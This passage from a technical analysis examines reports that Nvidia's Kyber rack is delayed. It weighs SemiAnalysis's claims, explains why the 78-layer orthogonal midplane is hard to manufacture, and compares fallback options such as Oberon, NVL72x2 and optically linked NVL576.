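SemiAnalysis's June warnings came much closer to predicting a Kyber delay. Coinlive relayed them from another news site, Odaily. SemiAnalysis expected large-scale shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt power equipment to slip to 2028. It also expected 2027 shipments of co-packaged optics to fall short of market expectations, with mass production possibly delayed to 2028 or 2029. It attributed the optics delay to cost, the difficulty of integrating the optics with switch chips, and the share of optical connections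 that failed in manufacturing. It warned that suppliers for Rubin Ultra and Kyber would face schedule pressure.

Nvidia designed Kyber for an 800-volt supply, not the 400-volt equipment that SemiAnalysis expected to arrive on schedule from 2026. If SemiAnalysis was right in June about the 800-volt equipment, Nvidia would have struggled to deploy Kyber widely in 2027 even with a perfect midplane. In its July thread, SemiAnalysis identified a different obstacle, the midplane, and went from a general warning about schedules to reporting a specific delay.

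The June and July reports may not be independent evidence for the same conclusion. If Nvidia had already told its suppliers that Kyber would come later, power-equipment makers would also have seen their orders move to 2028, and SemiAnalysis could have learned of the same decision from two sets of suppliers. Morgan Stanley agreed with the June report that the optics were late but disputed the delay to 800-volt power, according to a Wallstreetcn headline of 10 June.

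The genuinely new claims in July were therefore the length of the Kyber delay, the midplane as its cause, and the cancellation of NVL72x2.

### SemiAnalysis and its business

SemiAnalysis is a research firm led by Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the March review. It publishes a newsletter with free and paid sections, tests AI hardware, and sells research to investors and to the industry it writes about. In the March review, it advertised that research as "trusted by all major hyperscalers, semiconductor companies, and AI Labs". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

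SemiAnalysis's main products are detailed models of the supply chain. One lists the components of the Vera Rubin NVL72 and their power use, including circuit boards, connectors, cooling plates and the rails that hold the trays. Another, the Accelerator Model, forecasts production of AI chips from Nvidia and competitors such as AMD and Broadcom. According to 李, SemiAnalysis builds it with information from suppliers of materials, chip factories, component makers and server manufacturers, and compares this with what cloud companies and AI laboratories are buying and installing. The firm contrasts its approach with that of Wall Street analysts, who it believes keep their forecasts low so that companies can beat them.

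A network like this could plausibly learn of a problem with a circuit board before Nvidia announced it, because a board maker knows how many of its boards fail and a server manufacturer knows when Nvidia changes a delivery date. But a supplier sees only its own part of the project, so it may not know whether Nvidia has found a second supplier or started on a different design. It may also have reasons to blame the delay on another company's component.

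SemiAnalysis also adds its own reasoning to what suppliers report. In March, Patel and colleagues wrote that all the supply-chain evidence pointed to Nvidia's next NVSwitch having the same bandwidth as the current one. They found this illogical and believed the real figure was twice as high. Elsewhere in the article, they used the lower figure to calculate that Kyber needs 72 switches. Readers of that article can tell which claims are evidence and which are opinion, but the July posts, as the press quoted them, don't make this clear.

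SemiAnalysis makes money by getting information early, and a dramatic post on X also advertises its paid research. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that they had told clients "multiple times" that Kyber would not use co-packaged optics, and only paying subscribers could see their list of suppliers likely to benefit from the new racks. The 30 June post about the four-die chip directed readers to the Accelerator Model for more detail, and the July thread ended with a note that the changes would affect makers of memory, circuit boards and servers.

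Investors can trade on these reports. According to Coinlive, SemiAnalysis was relatively positive in June about Amphenol, Vertiv and Legrand, and more cautious about Lumentum, Himax, Navitas and Wolfspeed. Amphenol makes copper connectors, which Nvidia will need for longer if optics are late. Lumentum makes lasers for optical links.

According to 龙's account of the reaction to the 30 June post, one X user accused SemiAnalysis of acting as a mouthpiece for AMD and the makers of custom AI chips, and another asserted that it had bet on Nvidia's share price falling. Neither offered evidence. The second accusation is also hard to reconcile with the forecast SemiAnalysis published that same day, which gave investors a reason to buy Nvidia shares.

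## Why is Kyber's midplane hard to manufacture?

The midplane is a very large circuit board with about 78 layers. It contains more than 5,000 pairs of copper lines, which must carry signals at speeds where designers normally switch to cable. Size, layer count and signal speed each reduce the share of manufactured boards that work. SemiAnalysis blamed the board for Kyber's reported delay, but the press accounts of its thread do not identify the manufacturing step that was failing.

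### What the board connects

A Kyber rack has two midplanes, one for each group of 18 compute trays. In the design Patel and colleagues describe, each GPU has its own connector to the midplane and uses 72 pairs of contacts in it. The two conductors in a pair carry the same signal with opposite polarity, so the receiver can cancel interference that affects both. Each of the rack's 72 switch chips has 144 pairs, one for every GPU. Each midplane therefore carries 5,184 pairs (72 GPUs × 72 switch chips) between 72 connectors on the compute side and 36 larger ones on the switch side. Every exchange between two GPUs crosses this wiring twice.

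Lockwood saw both the compute trays and the switch trays standing upright in the 2025 prototype. The 2026 switch tray must also stand upright, because it plugs into both midplanes, one above the other. However, Nvidia's name for the midplane, "orthogonal backplane", suggests that the switch trays lie at right angles to the compute trays, and 龙 describes a 90-degree connection. In that layout, every tray at the front would cross every tray at the back, so a signal could go almost straight through the board.

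If Nvidia keeps that layout, the compute tray at the far left has to connect to the switch tray at the far right, so many lines must run sideways across most of the board. Six pairs run from each GPU to each of the 12 switch trays. Thousands of lines have to cross without touching, which probably explains much of the layer count. According to heise online, the board may also carry power to the trays, which would require more layers.

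### Why Nvidia chose a board over cables

ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* notes that blade servers have used midplanes for years, usually with openings for cooling air. Kyber is liquid-cooled, so Nvidia can fill that space with connectors.

Faster signals had been pushing the industry away from circuit boards and toward cables. According to Connector Supplier's *Cable Backplanes Come of Age*, designers found that even short lines inside a board weakened and distorted fast signals too much. SemiVision, a semiconductor newsletter, writes that losses in boards rise steeply once a line carries 224 gigabits per second, the speed Kyber needs.

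Nvidia went back to a board because of the number of cables it would otherwise need. Tom's Hardware and 龙 relay an estimate that a cabled Kyber would need more than 20,000, and 龙 adds that the cables would make the rack over 30% heavier. The estimate looks about double what it should be. Oberon has 72 GPUs with 72 pairs each, or 5,184 pairs, which is close to the 5,000 cables Nvidia advertises. By the same count, Kyber would need 10,368. The higher figure would be right if each cable carried signals in only one direction. It is also close to the 20,736 pairs that Patel and colleagues calculated for NVL288, the unannounced system of two Kyber racks.

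Chu and colleagues report that the 5,000 cables in Blackwell racks already caused reliability problems, and they expected 10,000 to make failures more likely. Huang said in January 2026 that a cable-free design had cut the assembly time of a Vera Rubin compute tray from two hours to five minutes. The Chinese brokerage CITIC Securities expected an orthogonal backplane to simplify wiring and improve cooling, according to Zhitong Finance's *The PCB orthogonal backplane fully fits the AI server development trend* (2025). CITIC also thought that the board's size and layer count, far beyond those of ordinary products, could raise its price considerably.

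### The reported construction

Nvidia has not published the board's specifications, and the figures in most articles come from unnamed trade analyses, which Tom's Hardware cited in July. They describe three 26-layer boards bonded into a single 78-layer board with an area close to a square metre. The copper lines and the gaps between them are 25 micrometres wide or less, about a third of the width of a human hair. Impedance, an electrical property that has to stay nearly constant along each line, may vary by no more than 5%.

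龙 also lists the midplane's reported materials, which are M9 laminate, quartz cloth and PTFE. Laminate is the starting material for a circuit board, made of insulating sheets with copper foil on them. Manufacturers grade it by how little of the signal it absorbs, on a scale based on Panasonic's Megtron products. Blackwell's main compute board uses M7. The quartz cloth replaces the woven glass that normally reinforces the sheets. PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon, also absorbs very little of the signal.

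Other accounts differ. The brokerage GF Securities wrote in a June note, reposted on Weibo by 长庚星夜君 (2026), that M9 with quartz cloth had failed electrical tests and that Nvidia had chosen PTFE as the core material. GF also did not consider the layer count final. In March, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had reported that Nvidia was testing a newer laminate, M10, for the same board (Wallstreetcn, *NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin platform has started new material testing*, 2026).

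TrendForce's *Rubin’s Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs* (2025), in the version on the trade site I-Connect007, gives a still higher figure of up to 104 layers for a group of boards that includes a Rubin "midplane". The market-research firm was probably describing the much smaller midplane inside each Vera Rubin compute tray.

| Account | Layers | Main materials | Signal speed |
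|---|---|---|---|
| Wallstreetcn, citing Kuo, March 2026 | Not given | M10; glass may replace quartz cloth | Not given |
| 长庚星夜君, reposting GF, June 2026 | 78 or 108, undecided | PTFE, combined with M9 and quartz cloth or with other laminates | 337 Gb/s or more |
| Tom's Hardware, July 2026 | 78 | Not given | 448 Gb/s class |
| 龙, July 2026 | 78 | M9, quartz cloth and PTFE | 448 Gb/s or more |

The reported size of one square metre is questionable too. A standard server rack is about 60 centimetres wide, so a board that size would have to be almost 1.7 metres tall, and Kyber needs two. Unless Kyber is much wider than a standard rack, the figure probably describes both midplanes together.

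Seventy-eight is a high layer count, but not an unprecedented one. Today's high-end backplanes have 28 to 50 or more layers and take 30 to 40 manufacturing steps, according to the engineering site Connector Tips. A roadmap from the electronics consortium iNEMI lists backplanes with up to 60 layers and an impedance tolerance of 8%. The Japanese company OKI has made a board with 124 layers. Kyber's board would be unusual in combining so many layers with such a large area and such fast signals.

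### What 448 gigabits per second means

The 448 Gb/s figure is the sum of both directions. Chu and colleagues explain that current NVLink sends 224 Gb/s each way over the same pair at the same time. About 200 of the 224 Gb/s is data, so with 72 pairs, each GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second and receive as much. The total is 3,600 gigabytes per second, which matches what Tom's Hardware expects for Kyber's generation of NVLink.

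Some readers interpret the speed as per direction. *EP31. Vera Rubin AI network簡介*, by ytyuted, cites an Nvidia slide labelled "400G SerDes" as evidence that each line had become twice as fast. (A SerDes is the circuit that sends and receives the signal.) The number of pairs also fits that reading, since 36 pairs for sending and 36 for receiving make 72. But Chu and colleagues explicitly describe signals travelling both ways on one pair, and Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia has been unable to reach 448 Gb/s in one direction. The 337 Gb/s in the GF note matches neither reading.

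The difference matters because a board carrying true 448 Gb/s signals would have to pass much higher frequencies. At 224 Gb/s, a transmitter using four voltage levels sends two bits per symbol, or 112 billion symbols per second, and the board has to pass frequencies up to about 56 gigahertz. At 448 Gb/s, the board would have to pass up to 112 gigahertz with four levels, or about 75 gigahertz with eight levels, which are harder to tell apart. *下一代 AI 集群扩展中 448G 互连的性能评估与调制策略*, from the connector maker Molex, treats it as an open question whether conventional boards and connectors can work at that speed at all.

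Sending both ways at once causes a different difficulty, because each receiver picks up its own side's outgoing signal on top of the incoming one and has to subtract it. Engineers had already done this between dies less than five millimetres apart, but Nvidia does it over at least a metre of copper, according to Chu and colleagues. If the incoming signal has lost 30 decibels on the way, its voltage is only about 3% of the outgoing signal's, so a 1% error in the subtraction would leave noise a third as strong as the incoming signal. Chu and colleagues write that this generation of NVLink therefore tolerates much less loss.

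### Signal loss and impedance

At high frequencies, current flows only near the surface of the copper. At 56 gigahertz, most of it travels in the outer 0.3 micrometres, so surface roughness lengthens its path and wastes energy. The insulation also absorbs part of the signal, and more of it as the frequency rises. Neighbouring lines interfere with one another, and nearby power lines add noise.

Chu and colleagues describe sending a signal at 64 Gb/s in each direction over about 500 millimetres of circuit board inside a Vera Rubin compute tray as already challenging. Signals on Kyber's midplane run more than three times as fast, and some may have to travel almost as far, since the outermost trays are about half a metre apart in a rack of standard width. Kyber's signals also have to cross the GPU's own board, two connectors and a short cable in the switch tray. According to Patel and colleagues,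 Nvidia was looking at connecting the copper cables directly to the switch chip's package to reduce signal loss.

These losses make the 25-micrometre figure hard to believe for long lines. By a rough calculation, a smooth copper line 25 micrometres wide and 15 micrometres thick would lose about 99% of a 56-gigahertz signal's power over 30 centimetres from resistance alone. A line 100 micrometres wide would lose about 80%. In its roadmap, iNEMI expects lines in backplanes to become wider. The 25-micrometre figure may therefore refer only to the finest features on the board, or to how accurately a factory has to place them.

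Impedance depends on the width of a line, its thickness and its distance from the copper above and below. Wherever the impedance changes, part of the signal is reflected. The reflected share of the voltage is (Z₂ − Z₁) ÷ (Z₂ + Z₁), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the impedances before and after the change. A 5% change reflects about 2.4%, and an 8% change about 3.8%. A link that carries one signal can tolerate this, but in a two-way link, a 2.4% echo from close to the transmitter would be almost as strong as the weakened incoming signal in the example above. The receiver can adapt to cancel a steady echo, but this gets harder as the number of echoes grows.

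To hold impedance within 5%, a factory has to control the etching and the thickness of the insulation over the whole board. An etching error of 2.5 micrometres changes the width of a 100-micrometre line by 2.5%, but changes the width of a 25-micrometre line by 10%.

### Plated holes and their stubs

To connect one layer to another, a board maker drills a hole and plates its wall with copper, forming a via. If a signal enters at the top of a via and leaves at the twentieth layer, the copper below that layer is a dead end, called a stub. The signal also runs down the stub and reflects off the end. When the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the reflection comes back exactly out of step and cancels the signal.

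At 56 gigahertz, a quarter of a wavelength is about 0.8 millimetres in a typical low-loss insulator. Conventional factories can handle boards up to about 0.3 inches (7.6 millimetres) thick, according to an OKI representative in I-Connect007's *OKI Launches 124-Layer Circuit Board Technology*. If Kyber's 78 layers fill that thickness, each takes up about 0.1 millimetres, so a stub eight layers long would be about a quarter of a wavelength and would block the signal.

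The usual remedy is to drill out the unused copper from the other side with a slightly wider bit. The drill has to stop just short of the layer in use, because going too deep cuts the connection. With two conductors per pair and a hole at each end, one midplane could have more than 20,000 signal holes, not counting ground holes. Plating the holes is also difficult. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide through 7.6 millimetres of board is about 25 times as deep as it is wide, so the plating liquid does not circulate well in the middle.

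Building the midplane from three thinner boards lets the manufacturer drill shorter holes. But each signal enters on one face of the midplane and leaves on the other, so it must still pass through all three boards. The manufacturer must either drill some holes through the finished stack or make reliable electrical joints between the boards.

### Alignment, warping and bonding

Layers move when a press heats and squeezes them. OKI's representatives agreed that aligning the layers was a challenge on their 124-layer board and thought the limit for conventional production might be about 130. Alignment is harder on a larger board because the same percentage error moves its edges further. If a layer one metre long shrinks by a hundredth of a percent more than its neighbour, their far ends are 100 micrometres apart. A drill bit can then miss its target copper or hit copper it should avoid.

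Mixing materials adds to the movement because PTFE expands much more with heat than copper or quartz cloth. A stack that contains all three in uneven amounts tends to bend as it cools after pressing. Kyber's midplane has to stay nearly flat because dozens of stiff connectors on each side must line up with the trays.

PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans, does not stick well to other layers. It is also soft, and according to GF, drilling it leaves rough edges called burrs, which make mass production difficult. The new version GF described contains silicon dioxide to make it stiffer, and the manufacturer coats it with another resin before pressing on the copper. Chu and colleagues report that quartz cloth costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is harder to process, which lowers yields. For that reason, Nvidia was considering a return to glass in two boards of the Vera Rubin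 compute tray.

The choice of copper foil also involves a trade-off. Rough foil grips the insulation better, but the board supplier PCBSync explains that it makes the current follow the tiny peaks and valleys on its surface. For Rubin, Nvidia moved to a smoother foil, which gives the insulation's resin less to grip.

### Connectors, testing and repair

In Patel and colleagues' design, a compute tray has four connectors of 80 pairs each, or 640 signal contacts. If each contact needed 0.3 newtons of force (an assumed value), pushing in one compute tray would take about 190 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms. A switch tray has 1,824 signal contacts and would need almost three times as much force. The board has to withstand this force without flexing enough to damage a joint or a plated hole.

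When Lockwood examined the 2025 midplane, he worried about bent pins. It had about 10,000 pins on each side, though it also had parts that guide the trays into place. In its roadmap, iNEMI expects backplane connectors to become more complex and harder to press into their holes.

The factory has to test every pair. A simple electrical test finds broken lines and short circuits, but a line can pass it and still lose or reflect too much of a 56-gigahertz signal. With so many lines, a perfect board is unlikely unless defects are extremely rare. If each pair had a 99.99% chance of being good, independently of the others, only about 60% of midplanes would have all 5,184 working. To reach 90%, the factory could allow no more than one bad pair in about 49,000.

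A factory is unlikely to be able to repair a line buried between dozens of layers. Oberon's wiring is divided among four cartridges, so a bad cable means scrapping at most a quarter of it. A faulty Kyber midplane would be worse to replace in a data centre, because a technician would have to remove all 12 switch trays. Those trays serve both midplanes, so all 144 GPUs would lose their NVLink connections.

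### A yield example

The midplane is made by bonding three 26-layer sub-boards together, so losses at each stage multiply. The press and analyst accounts include no yield figure for Kyber's board, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 80% of the sub-boards are good and the final bonding succeeds 70% of the time. If the factory bonds sub-boards without testing them first, all three are good in 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and 36% of the finished midplanes work (0.51 × 0.7).

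If the factory tests the sub-boards first and bonds only the good ones, 70% of the midplanes work, but each failure destroys three boards that had passed testing.

| To get 100 working midplanes (invented yields) | No test before bonding | Test before bonding |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-boards built | 837 | 536 |
| Bonding attempts | 279 | 143 |
| Failed midplanes | 179 | 43 |
| Good sub-boards lost in failed midplanes | 370 | 129 |

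Once the factory tests sub-boards before bonding them, improving the bonding step helps most. Raising the bonding yield from 70% to 90% would cut the number of sub-boards needed from 536 to 417, while raising the sub-board yield from 80% to 90% would cut it only to 476. The example assumes that the early test catches every fault, but some defects appear only when the factory heats and presses the boards again.

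OKI's real figures are similar. Its 124-layer board had an initial yield of about 60 to 70%, which the interviewer considered good for such a difficult product. Kyber's board has fewer layers, but OKI's yield doesn't indicate the yield a factory would achieve at Kyber's size and signal speed.

### What suppliers have reported

Most of what is public about suppliers' progress comes from financial analysts who talk to the suppliers. Kuo reported in March that Nvidia had been testing M10 laminate with the board maker WUS Printed Circuit since the first quarter of 2026 and expected preliminary results in the second quarter. Only one laminate supplier, Taiwan's Elite Material, had qualified with M9, but three were taking part in the M10 tests. Kuo thought glass might replace M10's quartz cloth to make the board easier to manufacture.

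If the tests went well, Kuo expected mass production of the laminate and boards in the second half of 2027. Nvidia had promised complete Kyber racks in the same period, so even this schedule left almost no time to assemble and test the racks.

GF was more optimistic in mid-June. It wrote that the stiffer PTFE had passed its electrical tests and a check of whether factories could mass-produce it, and that production of the midplane would begin at the end of 2026. It expected China's Shengyi Technology to be the main supplier of the laminate, while Taiwan's Taiflex was still trying to qualify. But GF was reporting success with the material, not with a finished midplane. It also wrote that Nvidia had yet to choose between the 78-layer and 108-layer designs and would do so in July.

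GF also expected processing to make up more of the board's price. A high-layer board normally sells for 2 to 2.5 times the value of its laminate, and GF thought the new design could raise this to between 3 and 3.5 times. The laminate is expensive too, at about 2,500 yuan a sheet. PTFE accounts for only about 120 yuan of that at the prices GF gives. A manufacturer that scraps a finished midplane therefore loses both the expensive laminate and the processing, which is worth even more.

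Eight days after the GF note appeared on Weibo, *PCB/CCL Update* (车, 2026), written for the investment bank Jefferies, reported much worse news. In May, suppliers had begun to think a delay was possible, and by 22 June they thought it highly likely that Kyber would miss 2027 because the board was so sophisticated. Nvidia had already simplified the rack from four groups of compute trays to two, but the simpler version still had serious problems. Jefferies considered cancellation the worst case.

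Jefferies blamed the midplane 13 days before SemiAnalysis did. The two firms may have heard this from the same suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent tests of the board would be. Neither Jefferies nor GF gave a yield or test results for a finished midplane.

In late November, TMTPost's *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产* still described the board as having 78 layers. It also reported waits of up to 20 weeks for high-end circuit boards. Prototypes may get priority, but if Nvidia had to wait that long for each revised midplane, it could test only two or three versions a year.

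## What could Nvidia use instead of Kyber in 2027?

Nvidia's most likely substitute for Kyber is Oberon, the rack it already sells. Putting Rubin Ultra in Oberon would give customers the new chip but keep the NVLink domain at 72 packages. Nvidia also worked on two larger domains built from Oberon racks, NVL72x2 with copper cables and NVL576 with optics. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled NVL72x2 and would probably ship NVL576 late or in small numbers.

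### Rubin Ultra in an Oberon rack

This version was on Nvidia's roadmap before reports of a delay, and it needs neither Kyber's midplane nor an 800-volt supply. In its March technical post, Nvidia writes that its current racks share the same power, cooling and mechanical limits, and that more than 80 companies help supply them. A data centre with Vera Rubin racks should therefore be able to take Rubin Ultra without much rebuilding.

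Nvidia should also be able to increase production quickly. Ibarra and colleagues expected Vera Rubin to reach high volume much faster than Blackwell did, because Nvidia has since resolved the copper backplane's reliability problems and the new compute trays are simpler to assemble. Rubin Ultra would benefit too if Nvidia keeps the same trays. Tu (2026) reported in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that supply-chain sources in Taiwan thought a Kyber delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap.

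The original four-die chip might have needed more power than an Oberon-type rack can carry. Nvidia's 2025 figures for Kyber imply 4.2 kilowatts per package, so 72 packages would draw about 300 kilowatts. The copper bar in Nvidia's newest Oberon-type rack can carry 270 kilowatts. If power is proportional to the number of dies, 72 two-die packages would draw about 150 kilowatts.

### Two dies instead of four

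On paper, a two-die Rubin Ultra has no more computing power than the Rubin GPU that Nvidia already ships. Nvidia announced 100 petaflops for the four-die package, so a two-die version would have 50. Nvidia's post lists 60 exaflops for a group of racks with 1,152 ordinary Rubin GPUs, or about 52 petaflops each. The true figure per GPU may be slightly lower, since the group also includes other kinds of processor. Shilov expected Nvidia to get some extra performance from the smaller design to justify the upgrade.

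The clearer improvement would be in memory capacity. The four-die package had one terabyte in 16 stacks, so eight stacks of the same size would hold about 512 gigabytes, compared with Rubin's 288. An improvement in memory bandwidth is less certain. According to Data Center Dynamics, Nvidia's 2025 plan gave the Kyber rack 4.6 petabytes per second, or 32 terabytes per second for each package. Eight stacks at that specification would provide 16 terabytes per second, so they would have to run well above it to match Rubin's 22.

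Some reports dispute that customers would lose performance. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* relays an account from the Taiwanese outlet Ctee that Nvidia would put two two-die packages side by side on a board. This "2+2" arrangement would have the same four dies and 16 memory stacks as the original package, without a base so large that it warps. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* describes the same arrangement.

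SemiAnalysis and Ctee can both be right, because SemiAnalysis was counting performance per package and Ctee per board. The rack's performance depends on how many packages Nvidia can fit and connect. Zuhair expects four dies on each Kyber blade, but each of the 36 sleds in the March 2026 design was meant to hold 16. With four on each, the rack would have 144 dies, a quarter of what Nvidia first planned.

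A rack would need 288 two-die packages to get back to 576 dies. Each NVLink switch chip has 144 ports, so it could no longer connect directly to every package. Nvidia would need a switch with more ports, a second layer of switches, or slower links to each package. Zuhair also questions whether the boards have enough space and cooling for the additional packages. The 2+2 design therefore solves the warping problem, but Nvidia would also have to redesign the sleds and the network between them to restore Kyber's original performance.

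### NVL72x2: two racks joined with copper

The two Oberon racks in NVL72x2 would have stood back to back, putting their cable spines next to each other and keeping the copper links between them short.

Nvidia has not published the wiring, but the number of switch ports shows how it could work. An Oberon rack for Rubin has 36 switch chips with 144 ports each, so every chip can give two ports to each of the rack's 72 GPUs. Two racks have 72 chips and 144 GPUs, so every chip can give each GPU one port. Each GPU still has 72 connections and can reach any other GPU through a single switch. The pair needs no additional switch chips and has as many as a Kyber rack.

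The wiring is harder, because half of each GPU's connections would have to go to switches in the other rack. That would take 5,184 pairs of wires between the racks (144 × 36), about as many as in the whole spine of a single Oberon rack. Nvidia could have used fewer and accepted slower traffic between the racks.

With the full wiring, NVL72x2 would have matched a Kyber rack's 144-package domain using mostly hardware that Nvidia already makes. But cloud companies objected to its design and to the work of running it, according to SemiAnalysis. If that is right, large customers preferred to use a 72-GPU domain or wait for Kyber rather than use a 144-GPU domain in this form. That fits Oberon's test results, in which the gains from larger groups of GPUs often shrank well before 72.

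Accounts of the customers' objections are mostly guesswork. In its first article on the delay, Tom's Hardware wrote that customers balked at running two linked cabinets as one unit, which is more specific than SemiAnalysis's wording. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that SemiAnalysis did not list individual objections, and suggests servicing, cooling, cabling and data-centre layout as possibilities.

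Servicing is a plausible one. Technicians could still pull trays out of the front of each rack, and Nvidia says they can replace a switch tray in Vera Rubin while the rack keeps running. But each rack would block access to the other's spine, which is at the back. Operators who had struggled with Blackwell's spines would have had good reason to dislike that. To replace a damaged cable cartridge, they might have to disconnect and move a rack that weighs about 1.8 tonnes, which would interrupt all 144 GPUs.

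Layout is also a plausible explanation, because data centres usually leave an aisle behind each row of racks. Cooling seems a weaker one. Both racks are fully liquid-cooled, so they do not blow hot air at each other, although the pipes might be harder to reach.

### NVL576: eight racks joined with light

NVL576 would keep the copper spine in each of eight Oberon racks and connect the racks optically, in what Nvidia describes as a two-layer network. A signal between GPUs in different racks would travel over copper to a switch in its own rack, over fibre to a second-layer switch, over fibre again to a switch in the destination rack, and over copper to the destination GPU. Within Kyber or a single Oberon rack, a signal between GPUs passes through only one switch.

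The second layer of switches takes a lot of hardware. For every GPU to use its full 14.4 terabits per second between racks, each first-layer switch would need as many ports facing the other racks as it has facing its own GPUs. With the current switch chip, the system would need 864 chips, with 576 in the first layer and 288 in the second. Eight separate Oberon racks need only 288 in total. Nvidia has not said whether NVL576 would provide full speed between racks, and a slower version would need fewer chips and fibres.

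Plug-in optics would make the full-speed version very expensive. Huang's 2025 figures of about $1,000 and 30 watts per converter are consistent with one that carries 1.6 terabits per second. Each GPU would need nine optical links of that speed between the two layers, with a converter at each end, or 18 converters in total.

| Full-speed NVL576 with plug-in optics | Per GPU | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
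| Converters | 18 | 10,368 |
| Cost of converters | $18,000 | $10.4 million |
| Power for converters | 540 watts | 311 kilowatts |

Nvidia's Blackwell prototype, Polyphe, shows that NVLink can run across eight racks on plug-in optics. But because of the cost of those optics, Patel and colleagues thought the Rubin Ultra version was much more likely to use co-packaged optics (CPO). Nvidia had promised only "direct optical connections".

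### How co-packaged optics work

In an ordinary switch, the electrical signal travels from the chip across a circuit board to a plug-in converter at the front panel. The signal weakens on the way, so the converter usually contains a processor that cleans it up. The converter then uses the signal to control a beam of light, and a detector at the other end of the fibre turns the light back into an electrical signal.

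CPO places the optical engine, the part that converts the signal, right next to the switch chip. The electrical signal travels only a short distance, so it needs less cleaning up. The engine encodes the data by varying the strength of a steady laser beam, and sends the light straight into a fibre. Several connections can share one laser. Wccftech reports that in Nvidia's version, a 1.6-terabit link needs two lasers instead of eight.

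Nvidia already sells CPO switches for the slower network between racks. In November, the cloud company Lambda announced that it was using them to connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the companies called this the first large-scale use of the technology for production AI work. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to use the same optical hardware in its NVLink switches, so some of this experience should carry over.

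But NVLink needs far more optical capacity per GPU. Nvidia sells a CPO switch with 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second each. A two-layer network of these switches can connect up to 10,368 GPUs (144 × 72) at full speed, with about 8,300 terabits per second each way between the layers. A full-speed NVL576 would need the same capacity between its layers for only 576 GPUs, because each GPU's NVLink connection is 18 times as fast as an 800-gigabit port. So Lambda's network is good evidence that Nvidia can make working CPO switches, but little evidence about whether it could make enough of them for NVL576.

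### Yield, integration and cost

SemiAnalysis forecast in June that CPO would be late and blamed yield, integration and cost, according to Coinlive. Yield is a problem because one switch package needs many engines. A second-layer NVLink switch chip would need 18 engines of 1.6 terabits per second to use all its bandwidth. If, hypothetically, 99% of engines worked after assembly, all 18 would work in 83% of packages. At 95%, that would fall to 40%. The manufacturer also has to align each fibre with the engine to within about a micrometre, and the joint has to stay aligned as the package heats and cools.

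Integration makes each failure more expensive. A technician can replace a faulty plug-in converter in an ordinary switch, but a bad engine inside a CPO package can mean losing the switch chip and all the good engines around it. Nvidia's product page describes CPO as easier to install and replace than plug-in converters. That may be true of a whole switch, since a CPO switch has fewer separate parts, but it is less likely to be true of a single failed connection.

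The NVLink switch chip may also need changes. NVLink sends and receives over the same pair of copper wires at once, while optical links normally use separate paths for each direction. Nvidia would therefore probably have to redesign part of the chip or put another circuit between the chip and the optical engines.

These problems raise the cost of early CPO switches, although the technology should eventually be cheaper to run than plug-in optics. SemiAnalysis also thought some near-package optics projects might speed up. In that design, the optical engine sits on the circuit board close to the switch package instead of inside it. The signal has to travel farther, but a faulty engine no longer ruins the package. Nvidia has not announced an NVLink system of this kind for 2027.

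A few NVL576 systems could still appear in 2027 for testing, even if NVLink switches with CPO are not ready for mass production until Feynman, as SemiAnalysis expected.

### Could the same optics connect 144 GPUs?

If Nvidia can connect eight racks with optical links, it should also be able to connect two. Tom's Hardware raised this idea in July as a way to avoid the midplane, but noted that nobody outside Nvidia knew whether the optics could match Kyber's bandwidth and latency, or whether they were ready for large orders.

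Two racks would not need a second layer of switches, since the switches in one could connect directly to those in the other. But the existing Oberon rack has no free switch ports, because its 72 GPUs use all of them. To connect the racks at full speed, Nvidia would have to double the number of switch chips to 144. A signal to the other rack would take somewhat longer than a signal within Kyber, because it would pass through two switches and two optical conversions instead of one switch and no conversions.

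This design would need half as much optical hardware per GPU as a full-speed NVL576. With plug-in converters, each GPU would need nine, which by Huang's figures would cost about $9,000 and use about 270 watts. If GPUs spread their data evenly, only about half of it would go to the other rack, so Nvidia could halve the number of optical links again with little loss of performance in normal use.

Fibre would also let the racks stand in ordinary rows with space behind them, which would remove at least one likely objection to NVL72x2. But the optics would face the same shortages as NVL576, unless Nvidia accepted the cost of plug-in converters. Kyber was the only 144-GPU system in Nvidia's March plans for Rubin Ultra, and none of the July reports described an optical one.

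### Dies per domain and dies in total

The reported changes to the rack and the chip each halve the number of dies in a domain. Nvidia first planned a Kyber rack with 576 dies (144 × 4). With two-die packages, a Kyber rack has 288 (144 × 2) and an Oberon rack has 144 (72 × 2), a quarter of the original number. The table assumes 25 petaflops and a quarter of a terabyte of memory per die, in line with Nvidia's original figures for the four-die package.

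| Rubin Ultra system | GPU packages | Dies per package | Dies per domain | FP4 exaflops | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber as first planned | 144 | 4 | 576 | 14.4 | 144 TB |
| Kyber with two-die packages | 144 | 2 | 288 | 7.2 | 72 TB |
| Oberon as first planned | 72 | 4 | 288 | 7.2 | 72 TB |
| Oberon with two-die packages | 72 | 2 | 144 | 3.6 | 36 TB |
| NVL72x2 with two-die packages | 144 | 2 | 288 | 7.2 | 72 TB |
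| NVL576 with two-die packages | 576 | 2 | 1,152 | 28.8 | 288 TB |

Even the smallest domain in the table has room for very large models. Its 36 terabytes of memory could hold 24 copies of the weights of Kimi K3, which take up about 1.5 terabytes in a four-bit format. Smaller packages would also give each die twice the bandwidth if Nvidia keeps the NVLink speed of each package the same, because two dies would share each connection instead of four.

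A smaller domain does not reduce the total number of dies Nvidia can sell. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that the number of dies TSMC could make with its 3-nanometre process was limiting production of AI chips, and that high-speed memory was also scarce. Neither limit depends on how Nvidia divides the dies among packages and racks.

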